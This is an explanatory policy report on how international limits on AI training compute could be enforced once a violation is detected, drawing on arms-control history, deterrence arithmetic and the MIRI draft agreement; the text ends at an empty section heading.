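# Enforcing Limits on AI Training Compute After a Violation Is Detected

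## Compute limits, violations and possible violators

A compute limit is a legal or treaty cap on the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system, or on the number of AI chips anyone may run together without monitoring. Advocates want to keep developers from building systems more capable than people know how to control, and mostly propose the limit as an agreement between states.

No international compute limit was in force in early December 2026. The US-China dialogue that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent outlined in November concerns testing methods and incident alerts, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Evidence on what would happen after a limit was violated therefore has to come from export controls on chips, arms control treaties, national AI laws, and draft agreements that no state has signed.

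### What a frontier training run needs

Training an AI model means adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, through an enormous amount of arithmetic. Engineers measure the size of a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations, each of which is one FLOP. A frontier training run, one large enough to produce a model at least as capable as the best existing ones, uses thousands of specialised chips, often tens of thousands, for weeks or months.

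Nvidia's H100 chip is the usual unit for measuring AI hardware. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines one H100-equivalent as 990 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. An H100 draws 700 watts, about as much as an average American home, and 16 of them cost around $500,000 in 2025.

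Take a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents. At that price the chips alone cost about $3 billion. They draw 70 megawatts, and the whole site nearer 100, if one follows Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, who reckon 10 megawatts for every 10,000 H100-equivalents. Chips never train at full speed, because they spend part of their time waiting for data from memory and from one another. Suppose that each delivers 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, about 40% of its peak. Then:

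- 100,000 chips × 4 × 10^14 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second
- × 86,400 seconds = about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP per day
- × 100 days = about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP

For comparison, training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The example cluster can perform that many operations in under a day.

The 40% is an assumption. Scher and colleagues instead assume that chips run at half of peak speed at 8-bit precision, where an H100 is twice as fast. That gives about 10^15 FLOP per second per chip, so everything in the example would happen two and a half times as fast.

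### Two ways to state a limit

A limit on total FLOP applies to the training run. Koopmanschap and Barten list four published proposals, which set the threshold for an outright ban at levels ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Under the example's assumptions, the time a violator needs to cross the threshold also varies by a factor of a thousand.

| Cluster (H100-equivalents) | FLOP per day | Time to 10^24 | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^27 |
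|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3.5 × 10^24 | 7 hours | 3 days | 289 days |
| 10,000 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 3.5 × 10^22 | 29 days | 289 days | 79 years |
| 100 | 3.5 × 10^21 | 289 days | 8 years | 790 years |
| 16 | 5.5 × 10^20 | 5 years | 50 years | 5,000 years |

The other kind of limit applies to the hardware. Scher and colleagues would allow nobody to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility, and they count chips in different buildings as one cluster if a fast enough network joins them. An inspector can count the chips in a room in an afternoon, but to check a FLOP total she has to know what those chips were doing for weeks. The cluster rule makes the FLOP rule workable, because 16 H100-equivalents would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP on Scher and colleagues' assumptions, or five on the ones above. It would also affect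 very few hobbyists, since few own the half a million dollars' worth of chips needed to exceed the limit.

### Why the limits fall on chips

Chips are easier for governments to restrict than algorithms, the methods and code that developers use to train models, partly because so few companies supply them. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates almost all of the advanced logic inside them, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) supply the high-bandwidth memory. Each chip is also in one place at a time, and the electricity it uses and the heat it gives off can help reveal where it is. Algorithms are harder to contain because a researcher can remember one and take it elsewhere.

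Better algorithms weaken a chip limit over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate by Anson Ho and co-workers that the compute needed for a fixed level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a result that takes 10,000 chips now would take about 370 in three years. The transformer architecture behind today's language models alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to ban research that greatly reduces the compute needed for training, although they say they are not happy about it. They estimate that the top AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to monitor. Relying on this for enforcement seems optimistic, because they accept that a project on a new approach to AI might involve only a few researchers and ordinary hardware, which would be far harder to detect than a warehouse full of chips.

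### The draft agreement of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, which published their draft in November 2025. They think that artificial superintelligence (AI smarter than humans at every cognitive task) could well cause human extinction if anyone builds it soon. They therefore propose a halt with no fixed end date, which could last decades.

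The draft has fifteen articles. An Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, decides by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body handles daily tracking and inspection. The draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP and any further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the government concerned must submit the code and data beforehand, and American and Chinese inspectors must both approve in writing at the site. Anyone may train freely below 10^22 FLOP.

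Within 120 days of the agreement's entry into force, each party must locate every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents and bring it into a declared facility. Private owners may keep their chips and keep running existing models there, monitored through inspectors, cameras and power measurements. If those methods do not give the Technical Body enough assurance, the operator must switch the chips off. New chips are tracked from the factory until they are installed in a declared facility, and a factory that inspectors cannot track must stop making them. Purchases of AI chips will normally be approved for parties and refused for non-parties. The remaining articles restrict research, protect whistleblowers, allow up to 20 short-notice inspections a year in any one country, set out how parties may respond to a violation, and govern amendment and withdrawal.

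Scher and colleagues offer the text as an illustration. They say that they are not experts in international law, that their thresholds are best guesses, and that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

### Keeping track of the chips

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, compare this draft with seven other proposals. They start from the principle that any computing capacity large enough to break an agreement must be under control. Authorities must therefore keep monitored chips from doing forbidden work, keep new chips from going anywhere unmonitored, and find the chips that are already hidden. For each of these jobs, Koopmanschap and Barten look for a breaking point, the level of the limit below which the available methods stop working.

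Koopmanschap and Barten expect control of monitored sites to remain feasible even under a very low compute limit, since in the worst case someone can cut the power to a whole facility from a single point. This is physically possible, but if the facility is in a country that has just expelled the inspectors, the people who control its power work for the violator. Koopmanschap and Barten judge only technical feasibility and set aside such legal and sovereignty problems. Tracking new chips also seems feasible to them, because so few factories exist and production can stop as a last resort.

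Hidden chips are the weak point, because smaller sites are harder to detect. A site of 10,000 H100-equivalents needs cooling equipment that looks too large for its building of roughly 2,000 square metres. At a site of 1,000, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or supermarket, and a site of 100 fits into a 12-metre shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hidden sites become hard to find below roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 megawatts. This threshold rests on one open-source analysis, in which Joshua Clymer's satellite-image classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below. Intelligence agencies may well find smaller sites, but a careful owner may hide larger ones. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

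Satellites are less useful for enforcing a low limit, because sites too small for them to detect can break it quickly. The largest site that satellites would miss passes 10^24 FLOP in about three days and 10^25 in a month, but needs eight years to reach 10^27. Enforcing a limit as strict as MIRI's therefore depends on sales records, informers and inspections to find the sites that could break it. With a limit of 10^27, satellites could find a much larger share of those sites, at least until better algorithms forced governments to lower the limit.

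Sales records make it possible to trace most frontier AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Epoch AI counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and has traced 15.7 million to the company that owns them. It attributes 1.12 million of the rest to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace much of this remainder and leave about a million chips unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. If those chips are about as fast as H100s, a cluster of that size would have ten times the computing power of the example cluster. Knowing who owns a chip also does not establish where it is. Epoch AI has identified the facilities that house only 15% of the total, although it looked only for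 large sites that it could verify from public sources.

Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis ends once a violation is found. They explicitly exclude the institutions that penalise violations, and they list among their limitations that they do not specify what response should follow or what would make it a deterrent.

### Who might break a limit, and how

A company inside a state that has joined the agreement is the easiest violator to deal with, because the government has promised to stop it and can use its police and courts to do so. The MIRI draft makes each state answerable for "any entity within its jurisdiction". Cases that cross borders are more complicated. Scher and colleagues give the example of a firm in one country whose employee works in a second country and operates chips in a third. Their research ban makes each state responsible for the part that takes place on its own territory.

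Smuggling networks can commit an offence without training anything, by moving chips to buyers who could not get them openly. The offence comes before any forbidden training run, and arresting the smugglers does not switch off chips they have already delivered. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 100,000 and 1 million H100s have been smuggled into China. The estimate is very loose, but even its lower end would fill the example cluster. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that the United States and nine partners pledged in November 2026 to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology.

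A small state usually has to import its AI chips, which gives its suppliers leverage. But if the state never joined the agreement, training a large model does not violate it. The MIRI draft tries to close this gap by denying chips to non-parties from the outset and by declaring that forbidden development anywhere threatens every party.

Most of these levers are weaker against a great power, which in practice means the United States or China. Such a country already has a large stock of chips, intelligence services that can help hide them, and the means to retaliate. Under the MIRI draft, it would also sit on the council that decides how to respond.

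The type of violation matters as much as the identity of the violator. At a declared site, an operator might exceed the limit by training a new model on chips that it reports are answering users' questions. The authorities know the address and the operator, but they have little time to act because the example cluster passes 10^24 FLOP in seven hours. At a hidden site, they first have to find the building, and by then the violator may have a finished model.

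Diverted chips are chips that are no longer tracked, either because they went missing on the way from the factory or because they left a declared facility under a false description. The MIRI draft counts broken chips as working until officials certify their destruction, so an owner can't account for missing chips just by claiming they broke. Diversion tends to leave the most time for a response, because whoever has the chips must still house, connect and power them before training can begin.

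A state could also withdraw openly. The MIRI draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must give up or disable every cluster above the 16-chip threshold, along with its advanced chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such barriers are hard to make effective. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite UN sanctions. A state that gave notice but kept its chips and ran 100,000 H100-equivalents for the whole year would reach about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP by the time its withdrawal took effect, more than any of the four proposals would allow.

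## Why detection alone does not deter

When a state announces its withdrawal and keeps its chips, inspectors have nothing left to find, and the state can carry on if the other parties do little in response. A secret violator may also expect discovery to bring only a few angry statements, in which case better inspections will not deter it.

Fred Charles Iklé argued that detection alone does not deter violations of nuclear arms control agreements, first in a RAND Corporation memorandum, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), and then in a *Foreign Affairs* article, *After Detection—What?* (1961). The nuclear powers were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests, and much of the debate concerned how to spot a secret one. Lawrence Finkelstein's *Arms inspection* (1962) lists Project Vela, which studied ways of detecting nuclear tests, as the largest American research investment in arms control,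 with a budget of $60 million in a single year. Iklé thought that governments also had to study what would happen after a violation was detected. A state tempted to cheat compares what it would gain with what it expects to suffer. Even a very high chance of detection will not stop it if it thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

### The consequences a violator might fear

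Iklé's memorandum examines four possible consequences of a detected violation: the reaction of world opinion, the injured country's political reaction, military measures that restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement, and measures that go beyond restoration. Brad Roberts, an American defence analyst, summarised and reassessed the later article in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question* (2001).

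Iklé was especially doubtful about world opinion. He thought that the public forgets quickly and that its anger would rarely lead to political or military changes that hurt the violator. He saw some use in political and economic sanctions but expected them to work better on a cautious violator than an adventurous one. He also doubted that governments would keep sanctions up for long, or that sanctions would achieve much without military measures to back them.

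Restoration means cancelling whatever military advantage the violator has gained. If one side breaks a test ban, for example, the other resumes its own tests. But Iklé summed up the violator's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even", because a violator who is caught ends up no worse off than if there had been no agreement, while one who escapes detection comes out ahead.

Restoration is even less attractive as a response to a broken compute limit. The injured states would have to restart the frontier training that the limit exists to stop. If Scher and colleagues are right about superintelligence, those states would be adding to the danger they had agreed to avoid. Roberts describes a similar difficulty with biological weapons, which the United States gave up in 1969 and would not rebuild in response to Russian violations of the ban.

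Iklé therefore put more weight on measures that go beyond restoration. A state that discovers a violation has reason to think its rival is hostile, and it can respond by abandoning negotiated restraint and building forces it would not otherwise have built. A potential violator then has to consider that cheating could leave it weaker in the long run. But the threat also burdens the state that makes it. Iklé wrote of a "double sacrifice", meaning higher military spending and the risk of a more intense arms race.

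### Why governments hesitate

An injured government may decide that it has more to lose from a confrontation than from the violation. Iklé thought such a government might be pursuing long-term policies that seemed more promising than countering an evasion that had already succeeded. He also expected people who feared nuclear war to oppose any military countermeasure. International organisations might help governments stay firm, but a violator could also exploit their weaknesses. Democratic governments need public support for costly measures, so the public would have to see their evidence as "authoritative and impartial".

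A larger response requires stronger proof. Finkelstein argues that governments will want ample, reliable and unambiguous evidence before taking a step that carries serious risks. He quotes the political theorist Hedley Bull, who wrote that an inspector's information matters only when it reaches people with "the power and will to act upon it". Research can improve that information but does little to strengthen the will to act. *The politics of verification*, a chapter published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), observes that technical problems in monitoring stay solved, while political progress can reverse almost overnight.

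By the time Roberts asked whether Iklé had been too pessimistic, enforcement looked easier in several ways. The United States had joined more than 30 arms control measures, and many treaties had their own inspectors or councils for handling disputes. The UN Security Council had become the last resort for violations of the main treaties. The most serious violators, Iraq and North Korea, were far weaker than the Soviet Union had been, so military action against them did not carry the same risk of mutual destruction.

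Other changes had made enforcement harder. Treaties now covered laboratories and factories with legitimate civilian uses, where a violation is much less obvious than a nuclear explosion. (A compute limit would have this problem too, since AI chips also have permitted uses.) Treaties also had more members, most of whom had little to fear from any one violator. Middle Eastern governments showed little interest in North Korea's nuclear programme, as did East Asian governments in Iraq's. Some permanent members of the Security Council began to put resuming the oil trade with Iraq ahead of disarming it.

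Many governments had also come to distrust American evidence. For instance, the United States had bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan and then failed to persuade critics that the plant had been involved in making weapons. Roberts adds that some governments must find it more convenient to argue about the evidence than to act on it.

He concluded that the context had changed fundamentally since 1961 but that the problem had "changed hardly at all". He found few examples of anyone bringing a violator back into compliance unless its regime had changed.

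*Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) reaches a similar conclusion from four cases: Germany under the Versailles Treaty, a Soviet radar, Iraq and North Korea. The threat of detection and punishment prevented none of these violations. The Soviet government built its radar even though detection was likely, because it expected the American response to be acceptable.

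These cases cannot establish how often deterrence fails. Koch and colleagues acknowledge choosing them because someone had cheated, and a state that considers cheating and decides against it leaves little evidence. The cases do show that fear of detection and response had some effect on Germany in the 1920s and on Iraq, which both made partial concessions when inspectors caught them. But the violator generally cared more about cheating than the other parties cared about stopping it. By 1927, Britain and France were tired of enforcing the Versailles Treaty.

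### When a violation pays

One can write Iklé's argument as an inequality. *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections* (1989), an American technical report, took a similar approach by combining the probability of detection with the value that an evader places on cheating. A simple version needs four quantities:

- p is the probability that the authorities detect the violation.
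- r is the probability that detection leads to an effective response.
- G is what the violator gains if nobody stops it.
- L is what the violator loses if an effective response follows.

An effective response here denies the violator the whole gain as well as imposing the loss. The violator keeps G with probability 1 − pr and suffers L with probability pr. Violation therefore pays if

(1 − pr)G > prL

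L must exceed G × (1 − pr)/pr to deter a violation. If the authorities detect 90% of violations (p = 0.9) but respond effectively to only 20% of the ones they detect (r = 0.2), then pr is 0.18 and L must be more than 0.82/0.18, or about 4.6, times as large as G.

| Detection (p) | Effective response (r) | pr | Loss needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 4.6G |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 4.0G |
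| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.4G |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 5.3G |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 4.0G |

When detection is already at 90%, perfecting it barely reduces the loss needed for deterrence, while a more reliable response cuts that loss by more than nine-tenths. The required loss depends only on the product of the two probabilities, so improving the lower one has more effect, whichever it is. A hidden site of 1,000 H100-equivalents, which satellites would probably miss, could resemble the last two rows, where even a perfect response achieves little until detection improves. All these values are illustrative, because there has never been a compute limit on which to measure r.

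The inequality also explains Iklé's complaint about restoration. If a response only takes away the gain, L is zero, and cheating pays unless detection and response are both certain.

This simple version assumes that the violator cares only about the average outcome, and that a violation always succeeds if nobody stops it. It leaves out the cost of the attempt and any embarrassment that detection itself causes. It also treats a response as either wholly effective or useless, but in practice a government might delay a training run or deny the violator part of the gain.

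More importantly, p and r are the violator's own estimates. An article in The Foreign Service Journal (2009), a magazine for American diplomats, points out that governments facing a deliberate violator will not know what chance of detection it assumed or what benefits it expected. A government may be determined to respond and still fail to deter a violator who doubts that it will. Koch and colleagues therefore advise governments to decide as far as possible in advance how they would respond to likely violations. They add that a government may be reluctant to reveal that it is preparing for others to cheat, although knowing this is what would deter a potential violator.

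Threatening a heavier penalty can weaken deterrence, because heavier penalties are usually harder for governments to impose, and the violator may doubt that they will follow through. With p at 0.9 and r at 0.2, a threatened loss of 5G is enough to deter. If governments double the threatened loss to 10G and the violator judges them half as likely to impose it, r falls to 0.1. Deterrence then requires a loss of about 10.1G, so the 10G threat is not enough.

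### Responding before the run ends

To deny a violator the finished model, a response must take effect while the training run is still going on:

time to detect + time to decide + time to effect < length of the run

A 100-day run on the example cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents can finish before enforcement takes effect. If inspectors need 30 days to detect the run, governments need 20 more days to agree on a response, and the response needs another 60 days to work, the response takes effect on day 110, ten days after the run has finished.

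If the response needed only 45 days, it would meet the condition by stopping the run on day 95. By then the cluster would have done 95% of the planned computation. Developers routinely save copies of a model during training, so the violator would keep one that was probably almost as capable as the finished version. The response therefore has to stop the run before the model becomes dangerous, and nobody knows how to determine precisely when that happens. The cluster would pass a limit of 10^24 FLOP in seven hours, so a response could affect only how far the violator exceeds it.

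Better algorithms would give governments less time to respond to a violation. If the compute needed for a given result falls threefold each year, the same cluster could achieve in about 33 days what had taken 100 days a year earlier. If inspectors still needed 30 days to detect the violation, governments would have about three days to agree on a response and carry it out.

Governments could gain much more time by catching the diversion of chips before training starts. If the authorities notice missing chips 60 days before the run begins, and need the same 20 days to decide and 60 to act, they stop the run on day 20, when it is a fifth complete.

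The time condition also helps explain why r may be low. Governments have to agree to act, the action has to work, and it has to work in time. If each has a 70% chance, given that the ones before it have happened, r is only about 0.34.

### Once the model is finished

When training ends, the violator has a file containing the model's parameters, which can be copied to other drives and moved to other countries. Running the finished model takes far fewer chips than training it did. Seizing the cluster may prevent the next run but will not recover the model. Inspectors cannot confirm that every copy of the file has been deleted in the way they can watch workers dismantle an illegal radar. Finkelstein described a related problem with secret weapons programmes, writing that if one party had already deployed enough to overturn the nuclear balance, reliable news of this would do the victims little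 good.

If punishment comes too late to deny the gain, the violator keeps G in every case and suffers L with probability pr. Violation is then worthwhile if G > prL, so L must exceed G/pr to deter it. This threshold is exactly G higher than when punishment comes in time to deny the gain. With p at 0.9 and r at 0.8, it more than triples, from 0.4G to 1.4G.

Late punishment may still deter the next violator, and taking away chips limits how many copies of the model can run at once. But a government that breaks a compute limit presumably expects a large advantage and thinks it can control the result. A fine or a trade sanction may not outweigh that advantage, and a sufficiently capable model might help its owner withstand the penalty. Against such a violator, governments would do better to rely on responses that stop the training run.

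### Managing violations without coercion

Iklé's approach assumes that violators weigh what they stand to gain and lose. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, in *On Compliance* (1993) and *The New Sovereignty* (1995), argue that most treaty breaches have more ordinary causes. States usually negotiate terms that suit them, and officials find it easier to follow a settled rule than to keep reconsidering it. States may fall short because the treaty is ambiguous, because they lack the money or skills to do what they promised, or because the necessary changes take longer than expected.

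Sanctions do little to fix such problems and burden the states that impose them. Chayes and Chayes recommend regular reporting, technical help, procedures for settling disputes, and persuasion. They also accept that a treaty can work well enough despite some violations, though how many depends on the treaty.

Roberts credits the arms control agreements since 1961 with securing a good deal of compliance from many states. Finkelstein thought that governments should sometimes publicly ignore a minor breach, or negotiate a clearer rule, if the cause was obscure wording or an administrative mistake. A compute limit would produce many such cases. An operator might count 8-bit operations differently from the inspectors and cross a threshold by accident, or lose the paperwork for a batch of broken chips. Cutting off the operator's supply of new chips would be a foolish response to mistakes like these.

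George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996) that compliance is often high because treaties demand little. They define an agreement's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. A deeper agreement usually gives each party more to gain by cheating, so it needs a stronger threat of punishment to hold. An undemanding treaty has a small G in the inequality above, so even a weak response may be enough to deter cheating. High compliance with such a treaty is therefore weak evidence that a demanding one would hold without enforcement.

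A compute limit would be very demanding for the United States and China, whose companies would otherwise keep training larger models, but it would require little of most other states, which have no frontier developers to restrain. Chayes and Chayes are therefore probably right about most members and most breaches, and Downs and his co-authors about the few violations that could defeat the limit's purpose. An environmental treaty may survive if a tenth of its members miss their targets, but one hidden frontier training run could produce the model that everyone else had agreed not to build.

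Coercion can backfire even when the violation is deliberate. Koch and colleagues find that the threat of military action may have been the most effective inducement in three of their four cases, yet they judge the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998 to have been counterproductive. Coercion is also easier to use well when inspectors clear up honest mistakes quickly, because a deliberate violator then has fewer innocent explanations to offer and governments need less time to decide whether a violation was deliberate.

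### What detection is worth without a response

Detection has value even if no response follows, although Iklé's argument can suggest otherwise. It can reassure the parties that others are keeping the agreement, and early warning lets them protect themselves even if they punish nobody. If a breach is unintentional, pointing it out may be enough. Deterrence also requires some chance of detection. If that probability, p, is zero, no threatened penalty deters, because the violator never expects to face it.

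But if a determined violator is sure that no effective response will follow, r is zero and even certain detection will not deter it. The value of improving detection further depends on the type of site. At declared facilities, where monitoring looks feasible, extra effort should go mainly into the response. At small hidden sites, detection is still the weaker part, so a government might prepare an excellent response and never find the site.

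## Deciding that a violation has occurred and authorising a response

Suppose power readings at a declared site of 100,000 H100-equivalents look like those of a training run, but the operator reports that its chips are only being used to answer users' questions. Inspectors have to establish what the chips are doing, governments have to work out who is responsible, and the accused needs a chance to answer before somebody with the authority to act gives an order. The cluster performs another 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP each day this process takes.

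### What counts as proof

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways of gathering evidence and gives examples of how a violator might evade them. An owner can put a data centre inside a power plant to disguise its electricity use, buy chips through shell companies, or keep a project small so that fewer people could inform on it. On-site inspectors will probably still need chips that log their own activity to tell a forbidden training run from permitted work.

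The suspect owns the chips and may tamper with their logs. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) discusses a partial remedy, in which the owner hands over enough information about a job for someone else to rerun a small piece of it and compare the results. This would help an honest owner clear itself, but a dishonest one could submit a genuine record of permitted work and leave out the forbidden job. Inspectors therefore also have to check that the records account for all of the chips' time.

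When violations are rare, most alarms from even a good test are false. Suppose, for illustration, that two of 1,000 declared sites are breaking the limit, and that a test flags 95% of violators and 1% of honest operators. It will flag about two violators and ten honest sites, so an accusation based on it would be right only 16% of the time. If a second test with the same error rates also flags the site, that figure rises to about 95%. The second test helps this much only if its errors are unrelated to those of the first, so a whistleblower's account would add far more to a suspicious power reading than another meter on the same cable would.

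Gathering more evidence and arguing about how much is enough both take time. Scher and colleagues let states take forceful action on "credible evidence", which their draft does not define. Investigators need not prove what an operator intended, because under the draft unauthorised development above the limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". But the same presumption would apply to a firm that exceeded the limits by miscounting its FLOP.

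### Who is responsible

Inspectors may be able to prove that a training run took place without knowing who ordered it. A customer can rent chips from another country under a false name, and the data centre's owner may know little about the work. Under the MIRI draft, the host state is responsible whoever ordered the run. But a government that knew nothing about the run could order the operator to stop, while one that commissioned it would have to be persuaded or forced to end it.

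Intelligence agencies would hold some of the best evidence but would hesitate to share it, because that might expose an informer or an intercepted line. The MIRI draft worsens this problem in the most important cases, where the United States or China is the suspect, because its Technical Body must pass everything it receives to both countries, even though it must also protect confidential information. An American agency with a source inside a Chinese laboratory would be foolish to submit the source's report. But if the agency withholds the report, other governments cannot assess it and China cannot respond to it.

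Mutual auditing would avoid part of this problem. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, published in July 2026, describes a scheme in which auditors would let the United States and China each be confident that at least 98.5% of the other's chips were at sites it could audit. Each government would then have its own evidence about the other and would not need an international body to tell it what had happened. It might still need to convince its allies, who would have no auditors at the site.

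### The right of reply and the cost of a mistake

Under the MIRI draft, the accused state must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. Scher and colleagues modelled this step on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days, but they think even five may be too long. In five days, the example cluster would add about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, or 17 times the draft's limit.

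A guilty operator can also use the time to wipe logs and copy the model. Once the Executive Council approves a surprise inspection, the host state has 24 hours to open the site. During that time, foreign officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles as they leave, but this does not stop anyone from sending a model out over a network. The host and the accuser must both approve the inspectors. The draft calls for lists of acceptable inspectors in advance, since a violator could otherwise spend weeks objecting to candidates.

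Acting without waiting for the accused party's reply would save time but make mistakes more likely. In July 1993, the United States accused a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship waited at sea for weeks until China agreed to an inspection in the Saudi port of Dammam. Inspectors working with American advisers found none of the chemicals. The United States refused to apologise, and Chinese commentators were still citing the episode decades later.

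A false accusation over compute could do similar damage even if nobody acted on it. The wrongly accused state would have a good excuse for resisting later inspections, and other governments would ask for more proof next time. If governments had already destroyed the cluster, they would owe its owner about $3 billion for the chips alone, and compensation could not undo the deaths from a mistaken military strike.

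### Voting case by case

The UN Security Council normally decides on each response separately. To impose sanctions or authorise force, at least nine of its 15 members must vote in favour, and none of the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) may vote against. Under the UN Charter, a party to a dispute must abstain from votes recommending a peaceful settlement, but not from votes on enforcement. A permanent member can therefore veto measures against itself or an ally.

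Iran's case shows how long this process can take even when the accused state has no seat on the UN Security Council. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear programmes, and its 35-member Board of Governors decides whether to report a violator to the Council.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| August 2002 | An Iranian exile group reveals secret nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak |
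| June 2003 | The IAEA's director general reports that Iran has failed to meet its obligations |
| November 2003 | The Board deplores Iran's breaches but does not refer the case |
| September 2005 | The Board formally finds non-compliance, by 22 votes to 1 with 12 abstentions, and leaves the date of referral open |
| February 2006 | The Board votes 27 to 3, with 5 abstentions, to report Iran to the Council |
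| July 2006 | The Council demands that Iran suspend uranium enrichment |
| December 2006 | The Council imposes its first sanctions |

Sanctions on Iran came 52 months after public exposure and 15 months after the formal finding. Lack of evidence explains only part of the delay. Britain, France and Germany feared that referring Iran to the UN Security Council would end their negotiations with it, while the United States wanted an early referral.

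The delay had some value, because Iran suspended much of its enrichment work for part of this period. Talks over a training run might also be worthwhile if inspectors could confirm that the chips had stopped. If they could not, the example cluster could complete fifteen consecutive 100-day runs in the time the Council took to impose sanctions.

### Triggers that require no vote

A treaty can instead set a response in advance that follows automatically from a stated event. Under the treaty proposed in Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!*, parties would pause AI development once AI safety institutes, which assess advanced models, judged the risks unacceptable. The trigger in that treaty is a judgment about risk rather than a violation. A compute agreement might stop all chip deliveries to a country once an undeclared cluster above 16 H100-equivalents is discovered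 there.

Someone still has to declare that the event has happened, and governments can put pressure on that person. The Pressler Amendment, a 1985 American law, barred aid to Pakistan unless the president certified each year that the country had no nuclear explosive device. Presidents Reagan and Bush wanted Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan, and they kept signing the certificate despite growing evidence of a weapons programme. Bush stopped only in 1990, after the Soviet army had left.

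An automatic penalty is harder to evade when the event that triggers it is public. India announced its nuclear tests in May 1998, and two days after the first of them President Clinton imposed the sanctions that American law required. A secret training run produces no comparable public event, so an automatic penalty for one would probably depend on a disputed technical judgement. If that judgement were wrong, nobody could stop the penalty.

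### Snapback

The 2015 agreement between Iran and six powers limited Iran's nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. Western governments wanted a way to restore UN sanctions that Russia and China could not veto. Security Council Resolution 2231 provided one, known as snapback, under which sanctions return automatically unless the Council votes to stop them.

A participant in the agreement would first take its complaint to a joint commission and then, if necessary, to foreign ministers, which could take 35 days. It could then notify the Council of what it believed to be significant non-performance. The old sanctions would return unless the Council adopted a resolution within 30 days to continue the relief. Russia and China could not prevent this with a veto, because a veto could only block a resolution that would have helped Iran. The United States, Britain or France could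 guarantee the return of sanctions by vetoing that resolution.

The United States tried to use the procedure in August 2020, two years after leaving the agreement, arguing that the resolution still named it as a participant. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members disagreed, and the Council took no action. The United States announced in September that the sanctions had returned, but most other governments treated them as still lifted.

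Britain, France and Germany, which had stayed in the agreement, gave notice on 28 August 2025. Iran had by then enriched uranium to 60%, against the agreement's limit of 3.67%. On 19 September, Russia, China, Pakistan and Algeria voted for a resolution to continue sanctions relief, but nine members voted against it and two abstained. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay failed by the same margin a week later. The sanctions returned at 00:00 GMT on 28 September, three weeks before the right to restore them was due to expire.

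Iran, Russia and China rejected the result, arguing that the Europeans had broken their own commitments and had not properly completed the agreement's dispute procedure. On 18 October, the original expiry date of Resolution 2231, the three countries declared that it had ended. Snapback prevented Russia and China from blocking the decision, but it could not make their customs officers and banks carry it out.

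Reimposing the sanctions also did not bring Iran back into compliance. Inspections had largely stopped after Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June, and in early September Iran agreed in Cairo on terms for resuming them. After the sanctions returned, Iran's foreign minister said the Cairo arrangement could no longer serve as a basis for cooperation.

Negotiators could copy the voting rule for a compute limit, but 30 days would be far too long because the example cluster would pass 10^26 FLOP in that time. A new agreement would also have to list its own measures and leave them suspended from the start, whereas Resolution 2231 could revive sanctions that the Council had already imposed between 2006 and 2010.

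The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a faster model. If one member requests a surprise inspection of another, the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. However, no member made such a request in the convention's first 25 years, so this rule has been tested much less than snapback. It also authorises only an inspection, which is easier to accept than a penalty.

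### The two routes in the MIRI draft

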